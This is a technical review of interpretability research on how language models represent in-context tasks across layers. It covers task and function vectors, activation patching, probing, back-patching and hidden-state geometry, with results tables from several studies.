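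If the approximation holds, W also predicts which vectors should work. Let u be the row of the output matrix for a label. Ignoring the final normalisation, adding θ changes that label's logit by u · Wθ, which equals (Wᵀu) · θ. Among vectors of a given length, the one that raises the two labels most in total therefore points along

Wᵀu(positive) + Wᵀu(negative)

Yang and colleagues built this vector for each layer and scaled it to the same length as the trained one. It matched the trained vector's accuracy at most layers, which supports a roughly linear description.

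Like any such matrix, W can be split into a rotation and a stretch. Applying only the rotation brought the early vectors much closer to the label words, and decoding them with the output matrix then gave words related to the task. The rotation was weaker at deeper insertion layers, and for late vectors W mainly changed their length.

A task vector that works in an early layer can fail in a later one just because the layers in between rotate it. Suppose the output matrix uses only the first of two numbers, and the middle layers turn every added vector by 90 degrees, so that (0, 2) becomes (2, 0). Adding (0, 2) before the rotation raises the first number by 2, but adding it afterwards leaves that number unchanged. A vector trained for the later layer would be (2, 0). The early vector fails there even though every step is linear and no information is lost.

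This weakens Todd and colleagues' argument that a near-zero late effect points to nonlinear computation. Adding the vector would have the same effect on the final state from every layer only if the layers in between left it unchanged. Their antonym argument still stands, though, and shows a limit of the linear account. If the change in the final state is always Wθ, the vector shifts the output in the same direction for every query, so any difference between the answers must come from what the model computes without the vector.

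For film reviews, a constant push, which adds the same amounts to the logits whatever the input, can be enough. Suppose that without demonstrations, the model gives a line break a logit of 10, "negative" 8 and "positive" 7. Adding 3 to both labels makes "negative" the top token at 11. The vector only has to raise the labels above other tokens, because the model already ranks "negative" above "positive". For antonyms, the push would have to change with the input, favouring "small" after "big" and "big" after "small". Yang and colleagues fitted W only on film reviews, so their results don't show that the linear account extends to tasks like antonyms.

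A transfer test also suggests that the trained vectors depend strongly on the label words. Yang and colleagues added the layer-16 vector for SNLI to prompts for the other tasks. Accuracy was 46.2% on RTE, which uses the same labels, "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on each of the rest. The vector evidently made the model answer RTE prompts with one of these words, but 46.2% is no better than guessing between them, so this result doesn't show that the vector helped the model choose the right one.

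After a task vector is inserted, the model still needs its later layers to produce the correct answer. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each attention head after the insertion layer contributed to the correct answer, then removed the top 10%. In all eight models they tested, this lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of heads at random. Many of the important heads came immediately after the insertion layer. A vector inserted near the end of the model reaches fewer such heads.

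### What a late failure shows

When an extracted vector fails at layer 24, a trained vector can still work there, so the remaining layers can still respond to some task vectors. The extracted vector may fail because it contains another query's answer, points in a direction suited to earlier layers, or is inserted after the heads that would have used it. A late insertion failure is therefore hard to interpret as decay, since each of these can happen while the model's own state still contains the task.

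When a trained vector succeeds, it shows that the remaining layers can use the task information it supplies, but it doesn't prove that this information survived in the model's own state. Researchers train the vector on correct answers, so it can supply information that the state at that layer lacks. A probe shows whether the state contains the information.

Researchers could test whether task information decays by separately inserting two late-layer states into a prompt without demonstrations. The first state would come from a run with the same query and correct demonstrations, and the second from a run with a dummy query instead. The first insertion should succeed whenever the original run did, because the late state already contains the right answer. If the second insertion fails but a new probe can still identify the task in both states, loss of task information can't explain the failure.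 If the probe fails too, decay remains possible, although the model may no longer need the task information once it has the answer. Tracing when information moves between tokens requires the patching experiments described in the next section.

### Different curves for different models and tasks

The common mid-layer peak comes partly from averaging and partly from testing few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested task and function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each model and task, they inserted the vector at every layer and kept the best result.

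The table gives the percentage of combinations in which that result exceeded a given share of the model's accuracy with five demonstrations. For function vectors, "default" means settings close to those Todd and colleagues used. The wider search also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and multiplied the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64.

| Method | Above 50% of five-demonstration accuracy | Above 75% | Above 90% | Above 100% |
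|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, wider search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even with the wider search, about a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half the accuracy achieved with demonstrations. In some models, inserting task vectors had no effect at any layer. In the others, the best layers varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors often worked well at one layer but poorly on average across layers, so inserting them at a fixed depth could miss most of their effect.

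The search probably makes the function vectors look somewhat better than they are, because picking the best of many settings favours lucky results. Each test used only 50 word pairs, so the standard error is about seven percentage points at 50% accuracy. Still, the large gain over the default settings shows that a vector can fail because of a poor choice of heads or strength. In Mistral-7B, the vector for capitals had no clear effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model.

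Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, but found no pattern that explained the differences. Further training to follow instructions improved the results for function vectors on average but worsened them for task vectors. A late drop that appears with one kind of vector may therefore not appear with the other, even in the same model.

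Whether accuracy falls in the later layers can also depend on the combination of task type and model. Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as choosing the animal from a list of objects. In GPT-J, the vectors' accuracy on these tasks was fairly flat across layers. In the two larger Llama 2 models, it dropped in the later layers, as it did on other tasks.

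### Task vectors that form only before an answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found the familiar mid-layer peak in newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They also compared states from different tokens in the same prompt, where each demonstration had a question marked "Q:" and an answer marked "A:". Inserting the state from the last colon, just before the answer, could usually make the model perform the task without demonstrations. States from other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break, had almost no effect on most tasks, even when the researchers inserted them at the matching token and searched for the best layer.

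Linear probes at all of these tokens nevertheless identified which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated, with almost perfect accuracy. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may explain some of this accuracy, but the probes also did well on tasks that shared a vocabulary. An insertion can therefore fail even when the state contains clear information about the task. That information may be in a form that the later layers do not use at that token.

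Inserting task vectors worked poorly for two of the 14 tasks, which required the model to count the colours or fruits in a short list. The Gemma models improved at these tasks with more demonstrations, but task vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks need several steps that a state at one token does not capture. They also note that replacing a middle-layer state may erase information that earlier layers had built up.

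A single vector can also carry only part of a task. When the prompt required several operations in a row, such as an antonym and then a translation, inserting the vector from the colon made the model perform only the first. States that supported the later operations formed at the commas just before those answers. Inserting only the commas' states did not fully restore the later operations, so Li and colleagues infer that the information is spread over the colon and the commas. An experiment that inserts only the colon's state would show little sign of the later operations at any layer, even though the model performs them when given the full prompt.

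## Tracing copied information by patching

A patch can affect the answer only through what later layers take from the patched state. For copied information, the choice of token therefore matters as much as the choice of layer. Suppose that in layers 3 and 4 of a 12-layer model, attention copies the class of the first review into the label that follows it. In layers 7 and 8, heads at the last colon use that class to select which label to copy. Researchers run the model again with the first review's class reversed, then patch states from that run into the original run, one position and one layer at a time. The table shows how much of the change in the answer each patch reproduces.

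| Patched position | After layer 2 | After layer 5 | After layer 7 | After layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the first review | All | None | None | None |
| First label | None | All | Part | None |
| Last colon | None | None | Part | All |

The effect of patching the first label peaks in the middle of the network and falls to zero, even though the model is working correctly. The label's state may still contain the class after layer 10, but no later attention head uses it. To tell whether the information has been copied to another token or lost, researchers have to check whether the effect grows at another token as it fades at the first label.

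### A handover between names and markers

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) measured both the source and the destination of copied information in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. The model computes each option's score from a marker token in front of it. To make names and descriptions conflict, the researchers moved every name to another option's description. A fine-tuned version of Laya then chose the option with the right name, and therefore the wrong description, on 66.9% of 320 questions.

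They next saved states from the run with the original names and patched them into the run with swapped names. The margin here is the score of the option with the correct description minus the score of the highest-scoring other option.

restoration = (patched margin − swapped margin) / (original margin − swapped margin)

The table gives the results for half of the questions. The other half showed the same pattern.

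| Patched tokens | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Correcting the names repairs the decision almost completely up to layer 15 but has no effect by layer 24. Correcting the markers does almost nothing up to layer 12, because later layers copy information from the swapped names into them again, but repairs the decision completely by layer 24. Patching the descriptions, the question or the text the question refers to restores at most 0.05 at any layer.

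Khan and colleagues identified the same layers with a second method. They blocked attention from each marker to its own name in layers 14–17, which cut the share of name-based choices from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. When they blocked the same attention in layers 12–15 or 18–21, the share stayed above 50%.

They also fine-tuned a version on questions with randomised names, and it followed the name on only 10.9% of the 951 questions. But when they blocked its markers from reading the descriptions, it followed the name more than half of the time. The markers in this version still read the name, but the description normally outweighed it. Attention can therefore keep copying information that no longer shows in the model's behaviour.

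Laya is an encoder, in which tokens attend both forwards and backwards, and all the questions were synthetic. The results clearly show what a handover looks like, but they are only indirect evidence about models that generate text. They also don't show whether the name tokens still encode the names after layer 20.

### Labels as entries in a memory

Gao and Gao trace a handover in the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each line of their prompts contains a sentence, an arrow and a label, except the last, which ends at the arrow. The sentences belong to two classes, such as animals and food.

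The experiments compare pairs of prompts that align token for token and differ in only one respect. One kind of pair swaps the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout. Another replaces the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the other class but keeps the original label. A third changes the class of the query. The control replaces a sentence with another of the same class and length, which should not affect the answer.

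A head's attention to a token depends on the token's key, and what the head copies depends on the token's value. Gao and Gao patched keys and values separately for the eight most selective heads in Qwen3-4B that read the label tokens. The table shows the change in the margin, in nats.

| Difference between the prompts | Full effect | Keys of eight heads | Values of eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
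| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence from the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The label's identity acts through the values, and the class of the preceding sentence acts through the keys. Gao and Gao therefore describe each label token as a memory entry with the class as its address and the label as its content.

The class of a demonstration determines where the last arrow attends, but the heads mainly copy the label. A probe at the arrow may therefore fail to detect the first demonstration's class even though the model has used it correctly, so this failure alone should not count as a loss.

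When a sentence was replaced with another of the same class as a control, the margin moved by 0.08 nats (95% interval −0.07 to 0.23). Patches from this control prompt changed the margin by at most 0.06 nats. Changing the wording alone therefore has almost no effect, so the effect of replacing a sentence comes from its class.

### When the models read the class

In Llama-3.2-3B, the sentence swap described earlier changed the margin by −0.23 nats. Patching the label tokens reproduced −0.15 nats in each of the two middle layer bands but only −0.04 in the last band, layers 21–27. Gao and Gao conclude that the model has already read the class before this last band. A separate search supports their conclusion, because it found seven heads in layers 12–15 that attend to the label tokens from the last arrow and help produce the answer.

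These small shifts call for some caution because Llama's preference was weak, with a margin of only 0.40 nats on prompts with six demonstrations. Reading also happens at different depths in different models. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, patching the label tokens in layers 21–29 reproduced −2.35 of the −2.87 shift. A cut-off three-quarters of the way through the layers would come after most of the reading in Llama but in the middle of it in Qwen.

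The effect is weak in Llama's last band, and Cho and colleagues found a late decline after moving a classifier from the colon to the label token. Neither result shows whether the class is still present at the label tokens.

Some patches succeed in any transformer, even one with random weights. When Gao and Gao exchanged the labels and then patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, they reproduced the full −7.18. They prove that this had to happen. All other positions start with identical tokens in the two prompts, and at each layer they attend only to one another and to the patched label tokens, so they compute exactly what they would in the other prompt. Only patches restricted to certain layers, or to keys or values alone, show where the model performs this computation.

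### From the label tokens to the output

None of the heads that write the class into the label tokens accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Writing the class also works better when it is spread over several layers. In SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao added a vector for the class to the label tokens in prompts where the model did not link class and label on its own. Adding it at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while splitting the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the gain to 0.20 at one layer but increased it to 0.69 over four.

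They suggest that each layer transforms the previous layer's output. Inserting information at a single layer can therefore understate the effect that information has when it builds up gradually across layers, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting failures of task vectors inserted at late layers.

Gao and Gao call the upper-layer heads that retrieve the labels "readers". Removing twenty of them from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. No single reader was essential, since removing one lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats.

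To find out where the readers' output goes, Gao and Gao replaced the output of twenty readers at the last arrow with output from a prompt with altered classes. With one type of invented label, this patch reproduced −1.08 of a −1.80 shift. The effect shrank to −0.81 when they also held the inputs of the attention heads in the last six layers at their normal values, and to −0.39 when they did the same for the last six MLPs as well. About a quarter of the readers' effect therefore passes through late attention heads, which Gao and Gao call copiers, and about 40% through late MLPs. The rest goes directly to the output. In Llama, fixing the late layers did not weaken the effect, so its readers do not depend on those layers to pass on their output.

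The model can also fail to read information at the label tokens. If no label repeats in the prompt, the readers in Qwen direct most of their attention to the first token, which is their default target. An internal signal for repetition normally shifts this attention towards the labels. When Gao and Gao added this signal to prompts without repeated labels, the margin in Qwen3-8B rose by 1.11 nats, compared with 0.09 for a random vector of the same length. A weak answer may therefore mean that the model did not read the information from its demonstrations, even if it encoded them properly.

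### Heads and MLPs that oppose the answer

In Qwen3-4B, twenty-four heads in layers 22–34 suppress the label that appeared most recently. Removing them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), compared with 0.22 for random heads. The full model's margin on these prompts was only 0.68, so the model prefers the right label much more strongly without these heads. Removing a similar set in Llama raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

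The opposing heads counteract the readers' stronger attention to recent labels. Without these heads, the model is biased toward whichever label came last. Removing them raises the average margin but makes the answer depend more on the order of the demonstrations. A higher average margin doesn't necessarily mean that more answers are right.

The late MLPs also reduce the answer's margin. The final hidden state is a sum of component outputs, so Gao and Gao could calculate each group's direct contribution to the margin. In Qwen, attention contributed 0.66 nats in layers 30–35 and 0.14 in layers 21–29, while the late MLPs contributed −0.11. When the query changed to the other class, the margin shifted by −1.33 nats overall, but the MLPs' contribution shifted by +0.25. Gao and Gao interpret this as a bias toward the label that appeared most often.

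Late layers can therefore lower the margin even when the demonstrations remain encoded and attention reads them correctly. The opposing components add a competing signal, which resembles overriding the information more than erasing it. This could contribute to a late fall in accuracy, but these experiments measure the margin at the final output, so they do not show that accuracy was higher in a middle layer.

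The details of a control can change such results considerably. To test whether the heads they identified were enough, Gao and Gao replaced the output of all other heads at the last arrow. When they used each head's average over ordinary text as the replacement, their set did no better than random heads. When they used averages over matching prompts, a set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin, and a set of 189 produced a larger margin than the full model. An earlier version of the test had accidentally mixed prompts with different label pairs, which changed one result from −0.28 to +0.49 nats, an error they corrected and reported.

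The account covers only short sentences, two classes and at most twelve demonstrations. Within that range, it is unusually well controlled.

### Random vectors in place of earlier tokens

If the last token's state already contains the information needed for the prediction, corrupting the states of all the other tokens in later layers should have little effect on the output. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this in four models with 32 layers each. After a chosen layer, they replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length, then ran the remaining layers as usual.

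They gave three of the models 194 questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?". Replacements in roughly the top 30% of the network did not lower accuracy, but those below a certain layer reduced it almost to chance. The researchers also replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. In the lower two-thirds of the network, this changed the answer to "Paris". In the top third, the models still answered "Rome", so by then the answer no longer depended on what the country's token contained.

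In another test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the earlier tokens' states at a chosen layer and passed them to every later layer. On the capitals questions, the models matched their normal accuracy when the freeze began at about layer 15, roughly halfway up. Replacing the states with random vectors did little harm only after layers 20 to 25. In the layers between, the models still needed the content of the earlier tokens but not any further processing of it. Later heads could evidently use states from layer 15, which is evidence against a large change of encoding at those tokens.

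Other tasks gave different results:

- On single-digit arithmetic, the researchers tested only Llemma, a model fine-tuned for mathematics. It tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of its layers.
- On questions about a passage, Llama 2 recovered its normal accuracy after layers 25 to 27, but Mistral and Yi never fully did.
- On news summaries, random vectors substantially lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral.

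A model that quotes or summarises a passage may need to attend to it again for each word it generates, so there may be no layer after which it can stop attending to the passage.

If random vectors leave accuracy unchanged, the later layers do not need the earlier tokens. A decline is harder to interpret, because the cause may be missing information or input unlike anything in the model's training data. All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the exact depths may not apply to current models.

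### Moving late states back to earlier layers

The right information can appear in a hidden state too late for the model to use it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hopping Too Late* with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. To see which name a hidden state encoded, they inserted the state into a prompt that makes the model describe it. John Lennon usually appeared in the early layers at the end of "Imagine", and Yoko Ono appeared in later layers at the last token.

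The researchers suspected that some failures occur because the model identifies John Lennon at a depth where the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his spouse. To test this, they used back-patching:

1. They run the prompt and save the state of one token at a later layer.
2. They run the same prompt again and insert the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. They let the run continue, so the state passes through the layers in between a second time.

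They tried this on questions that the models got wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own. Across six models, 32–66% of these questions were answered correctly with at least one combination of layers. Biran and colleagues conclude that the late states often contained the information the model needed, but the layers above could not finish the computation. If so, these failures, like some late task-vector failures, occur because too few suitable layers remain after the information arrives.

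The layers where the names appear only partly support the timing explanation. In Llama 3 8B, the name needed for each question, such as John Lennon, first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the names appeared slightly earlier in the failures. Back-patches at the last token support the explanation better, because they succeeded most often when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones.

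*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation, based on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer became readable at the question's subject only at layer 5.6. A model that solved the steps strictly in order could not produce this sequence.

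They suggest that MLPs in the early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. On this account, back-patching works by restoring early recall that was too weak the first time, and the number of layers left for the second step matters less.

Biran and colleagues tested only two-step questions, and the reversed order did not occur in those, so it doesn't refute their account of them. The final answer could also be readable early for a simpler reason. If a question ends by asking for a country's capital, its wording alone favours a few well-known cities. Under both explanations, the failures come from how the model retrieves facts from its weights, and later layers need not have deleted copied information.

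### How searching inflates success

Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any combination of source and target layers worked. Such a count rises with the number of attempts, even when each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. If n independent patches each succeed with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Llama 2 13B has 40 layers, which gives 780 ways to pair a later source layer with an earlier target layer. If each patch independently had a 0.06% chance of success, trying all of them would fix 37% of the questions. The reported rates for this model are 32% and 36%, depending on the token patched. Real patches are not independent, because neighbouring layers give similar results, and successes are concentrated in particular layers, which suggests that more than luck is involved. But the published rates come without a random-vector baseline.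 The researchers say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) did include a test with random vectors. The researchers used 1,319 arithmetic word problems and two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the answer alone. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. The researchers took the hidden state of a single token in the written reasoning and inserted it into the same layer at the end of the answer-only prompt.

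For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, including many where the written reasoning had gone wrong. But individual patches succeeded on average only about 20% of the time in the early layers and 31% in the middle ones. With a 20% success rate, 24 independent patches would be enough to give a 99.5% chance of at least one right answer. The researchers patched every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers, so a 100-token solution allowed about 1,600 patches.

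They then returned to the successful patches and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the right answer in 20.7% of cases, so those successes did not depend on what the state contained. This figure covers only patches that had already worked, so it is not a baseline for the 99.5%. A baseline would require repeating the whole search with random vectors and measuring the share of problems with at least one success. That share could be high, because the search makes hundreds of attempts per problem.

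A patch may also succeed by prompting the model to write out its reasoning after all. Three of the results in Mehrafarin and colleagues fit this explanation:

- In Llama, states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, while states from the numbers used in calculations succeeded 13.2% of the time and tended to produce short answers.
- States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than those from the last quarter, although most of the calculation was still to come.
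- In Qwen 2.5 7B, patches worked best at the final layer, with a success rate of 35.3%. Replacing a state there can change only the first token of the answer, because no later layer passes it on.

A single token can seldom contain the solution to a multi-step problem, but it can start a written solution that the model then completes. In that case, a successful patch from a failed attempt doesn't show that the attempt already contained the right answer.

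Researchers can avoid much of this inflation by choosing the layer and token on one set of problems and measuring success on another. Gao and Gao select their heads on one set of prompts and test them on a fresh set, alongside random heads from the same layers.

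## How hidden states change with depth

Researchers use probing and patching to look for something specific, such as a label or a task. They can also compare hidden states from layer to layer without decoding an answer. In the models tested so far, updates in the second half of the network tend to reinforce the existing state. If late layers generally erased what earlier layers had written, their updates should cancel much of that state instead.

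### The size and direction of an update

Each layer adds an update u to the hidden state h. The norm of a vector, written |h|, is its length, and the relative size of an update is |u| / |h|. The cosine between the update and the state is

cos(u, h) = (u · h) / (|u| |h|)

The cosine between a layer's update and the hidden state is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive cosine means that the layer adds more of what is already in the state, and a negative cosine means that it cancels part of the state.

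The cosine depends on the whole state, so large components dominate it. In the earlier three-number example, where the first number gives the class, suppose the second number is 20 for every review. An unfavourable review then has the state (2, 20, 0). The table shows three possible updates to it. For a favourable review, the signs in the first position are reversed.

| Update | New state | Relative size | Cosine of update and old state | Cosine of old and new states | Class |
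|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 20, 0) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.995 | Deleted |
| (0, −5, 0) | (2, 15, 0) | 0.25 | −0.995 | 0.999 | Intact |
| (−2, 5, 0) | (0, 25, 0) | 0.27 | +0.89 | 0.995 | Deleted |

A negative cosine suggests that a layer is removing something, but it doesn't show what. Deleting the class alone gives a cosine near zero, because the class makes up so little of the state. Shrinking the second number gives a cosine of almost −1 but leaves the class untouched. A layer can also delete the class while its update points mostly in the same direction as the state.

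### Smaller updates after the middle

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured these quantities in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems. The norm, or length, of the hidden state grew rapidly with depth. Some growth is expected, because an update at right angles to the state always makes it longer. Each attention step and MLP normalises its input, so in an untrained network their outputs all have about the same expected length. If every update had length 1 and was at right angles to the state, the state's length after n updates would be √n, and the relative size of an update would fall smoothly from 0.32 after 10 updates to 0.11 after 80.

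In the trained model, by contrast, the relative size of the updates stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, then dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

The cosines changed at about the same depth. They were near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a short stretch. Through the rest of the first half, they were mostly negative, meaning that the updates largely opposed the existing state. They became positive around the middle, as later layers strengthened what was already there. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other Llama and Qwen models they tested. Update sizes varied more between models. The later layers of the Qwen 3 models kept more of their influence, and in Qwen 3 32B they contributed more than the early layers.

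If negative cosines reflect removal, most of it happens in the first half of the network, too early to explain a late fall in accuracy. Late updates are also small, which is evidence against general erasure because a layer can't cancel a component longer than its own update. But a class signal may be only a tenth as long as the state, as in the example, and an update of that size is enough to delete it. Averaging the cosines could also hide the effect of the late heads that suppress the most recent label, which Gao and Gao found by ablation.

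Csordás and colleagues mention two limits of this measure. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so the simple interpretation of the cosine may not apply. Also, when one update both removes old features and writes new ones, the cosine does not reflect the new ones.

Norm growth can also weaken information that no layer has removed, as in the original three-number example, where a longer vector lowered the lens value. A retrained probe can still read the information if the other components do not vary too much. But later layers normalise the state before using it, so they need larger weights to respond to the information as strongly.

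Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed these updates little, although it still affected the prediction at the current token. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for some layers near the top.

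When Llama 3.1 8B was given an arithmetic problem, replacing the state of one prompt token at a time with an average state changed the answer's probabilities if done in the first half of the network, but hardly at all if done in the second. Information at earlier tokens could therefore fade in the later layers without affecting the answer, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found on some tasks. The depth at which the answer stops depending on earlier tokens varies, and the Qwen 3 models used the prompt tokens through more of their layers.

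### Compression, then expansion

Hidden states can also show how clearly a model distinguishes between tasks. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used two groups of five simple tasks. One group involved letters, such as giving the next letter or its uppercase form, and the other involved lists, such as giving the first element or the length. All tasks in a group shared the same queries, so only the demonstrations showed which task to perform. They recorded the hidden state at the last separator, such as the final arrow, in 100 prompts per task, usually with 15 demonstrations per prompt.

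For two tasks, their measure is

(variance within task 1 + variance within task 2) / (2 × squared distance between the two task averages)

The variance within a task is the average squared distance of its states from their mean. For each pair of tasks, Jiang and colleagues take the ratio of the variance within the tasks to the distance between them. They add up these ratios over all pairs and call the result task-distance normalised variance. A low value means that each task's states form a tight cluster far from the others.

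The value fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. This U-shape appeared in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder, and also in Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The researchers call the fall compression and the rise expansion. The value was lowest at the layer where inserted task vectors worked best, and accuracy under the logit lens began to rise at about the same layer.

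Two controls suggest that the measure tracks the task. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had a flat curve at the start of training and developed the U-shape as training went on. The U-shape disappeared when every demonstration had a wrong answer. When up to 40% of the answers were wrong, the clusters remained distinct and accuracy changed little.

The measure can rise in the later layers without the model losing the task information. Suppose that the first number in a hidden state averages +2 for one task and −2 for the other, with a variance of 1 within each task. The averages are 4 apart, so the measure is (1 + 1) / (2 × 16) = 0.06. A later layer then writes the answer into the second number, which adds a variance of 16 within each task because the queries have different answers. The measure rises to (17 + 17) / 32 = 1.06, but a classifier that reads only the first number identifies the task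 97.7% of the time in both layers.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the expansion in much the same way, as the later layers combining the compact task representation with the query to produce an answer. Retraining a task probe at each late layer would show whether the task itself also becomes harder to read from the hidden states.

They also averaged each task's hidden states over many prompts and inserted the average as a task vector. The averages worked better than individual states, but their accuracy still peaked near the most compressed layer and fell in later layers. Averaging dilutes the answer to any one query, so answers left over from the original prompts probably aren't the only reason late insertions fail.

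### How late layers encode the task

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give more direct evidence that the task remains in late states but changes form. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences, so they knew which task had generated each one. In one experiment, a six-layer model learned three tasks, each a different loaded die, and every sequence consisted of rolls of one die. In another, also with a six-layer model, the tasks were three Markov chains, random processes in which the current token determines the probabilities of the next.

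Yan and colleagues define a task vector as the average state for a task minus the average over all tasks. They then tested whether a state is approximately a sum:

state ≈ overall average + task vector + token vector

The token vector depends only on the current token. If the sum of the task and token vectors accurately describes the hidden state, each task shifts the state in the same way whatever the token is, so the task information lies in a fixed linear subspace spanned by the task vectors.

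The table shows how well this worked at the end of long sequences. "Unexplained" is the percentage of variance that remains once both the task and the current token are known. "Interaction" is the percentage of the explained variance that the sum does not capture because the task's effect depends on the token.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice: unexplained | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
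| Dice: interaction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Markov chains: unexplained | 3.7 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Markov chains: interaction | <0.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 12.5 | 42.0 | 51.2 |

By the last layer of the Markov model, the task and the current token together explain 99.5% of the variance in the hidden states, but about half of that comes from the interaction between the two. An interaction can exist only if the states differ between tasks, so they still contain information about the task. The task's effect on the states now depends on the current token.

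The difference between the two kinds of data suggests why. The next roll of a die doesn't depend on the last one, so the model can predict it from the task alone, and the interaction stays small at every layer. In a Markov chain, the next token depends on both the chain and the current token, so the late states must combine the two to make the prediction.

This kind of encoding can prevent a linear probe from identifying the task. Suppose a number in the state is +1 for task A after token x and for task B after token y, and −1 for the other two combinations. If both tokens are equally common, the number averages zero for each task, so it contributes nothing to the task vectors. A linear probe that reads this number across all tokens can't identify the task, although a separate probe for each token identifies it every time.

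The small models also used the task directions to make predictions. In a middle layer of the Markov model, the researchers replaced the task component with a chosen mixture of the three task vectors. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and those expected for that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. In the dice model, they subtracted 1.5 times the task component, one layer at a time. Doing this at the first layer increased prediction error by 113% of what the model normally gains from context, and doing it at the last layer increased it by 362%. Subtracting more than the whole component inflates these figures, but the last layer's task directions clearly still affect the output.

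For pretrained models, Yan and colleagues have only observational evidence. They tested 12 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 word tasks such as antonyms and translation into French. They used R² to measure the fraction of a state's deviation from the average that lies in the task subspace. R² rose through the early layers, peaked between 41% and 71% of the way through the network, and then declined towards the output. The peak was 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B (layer 13 of 32) and 0.59 in Qwen2.5-7B (layer 20 of 28).

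Gemma-3-4B was the exception. Its R² reached 0.70, but R² was already 0.38 on ordinary prose with no task, so much of the 0.70 was unrelated to the task.

The late decline in R² is ambiguous in the same way as the expansion that Jiang and colleagues measured. When the state gains components for the query and the answer, the task subspace accounts for a smaller share of it, even if the task component is unchanged.

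Another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used a different kind of task and examined hidden states up to the last layer, layer 32. The prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, with answers that fitted one of five personas. The researchers expressed the hidden state after a new question as a combination of five persona vectors. At layer 32, the weight on the correct persona rose from 0.20 without examples to about 0.7 with 128, while the other weights fell below 0.1. In prompts for the psychopathy persona, the states for different questions clustered together at layer 12 but split at layer 32 according to whether the coming answer was "Yes" or "No". Some of the weight at layer 32 may reflect that answer, since different personas often give different answers to the same question.

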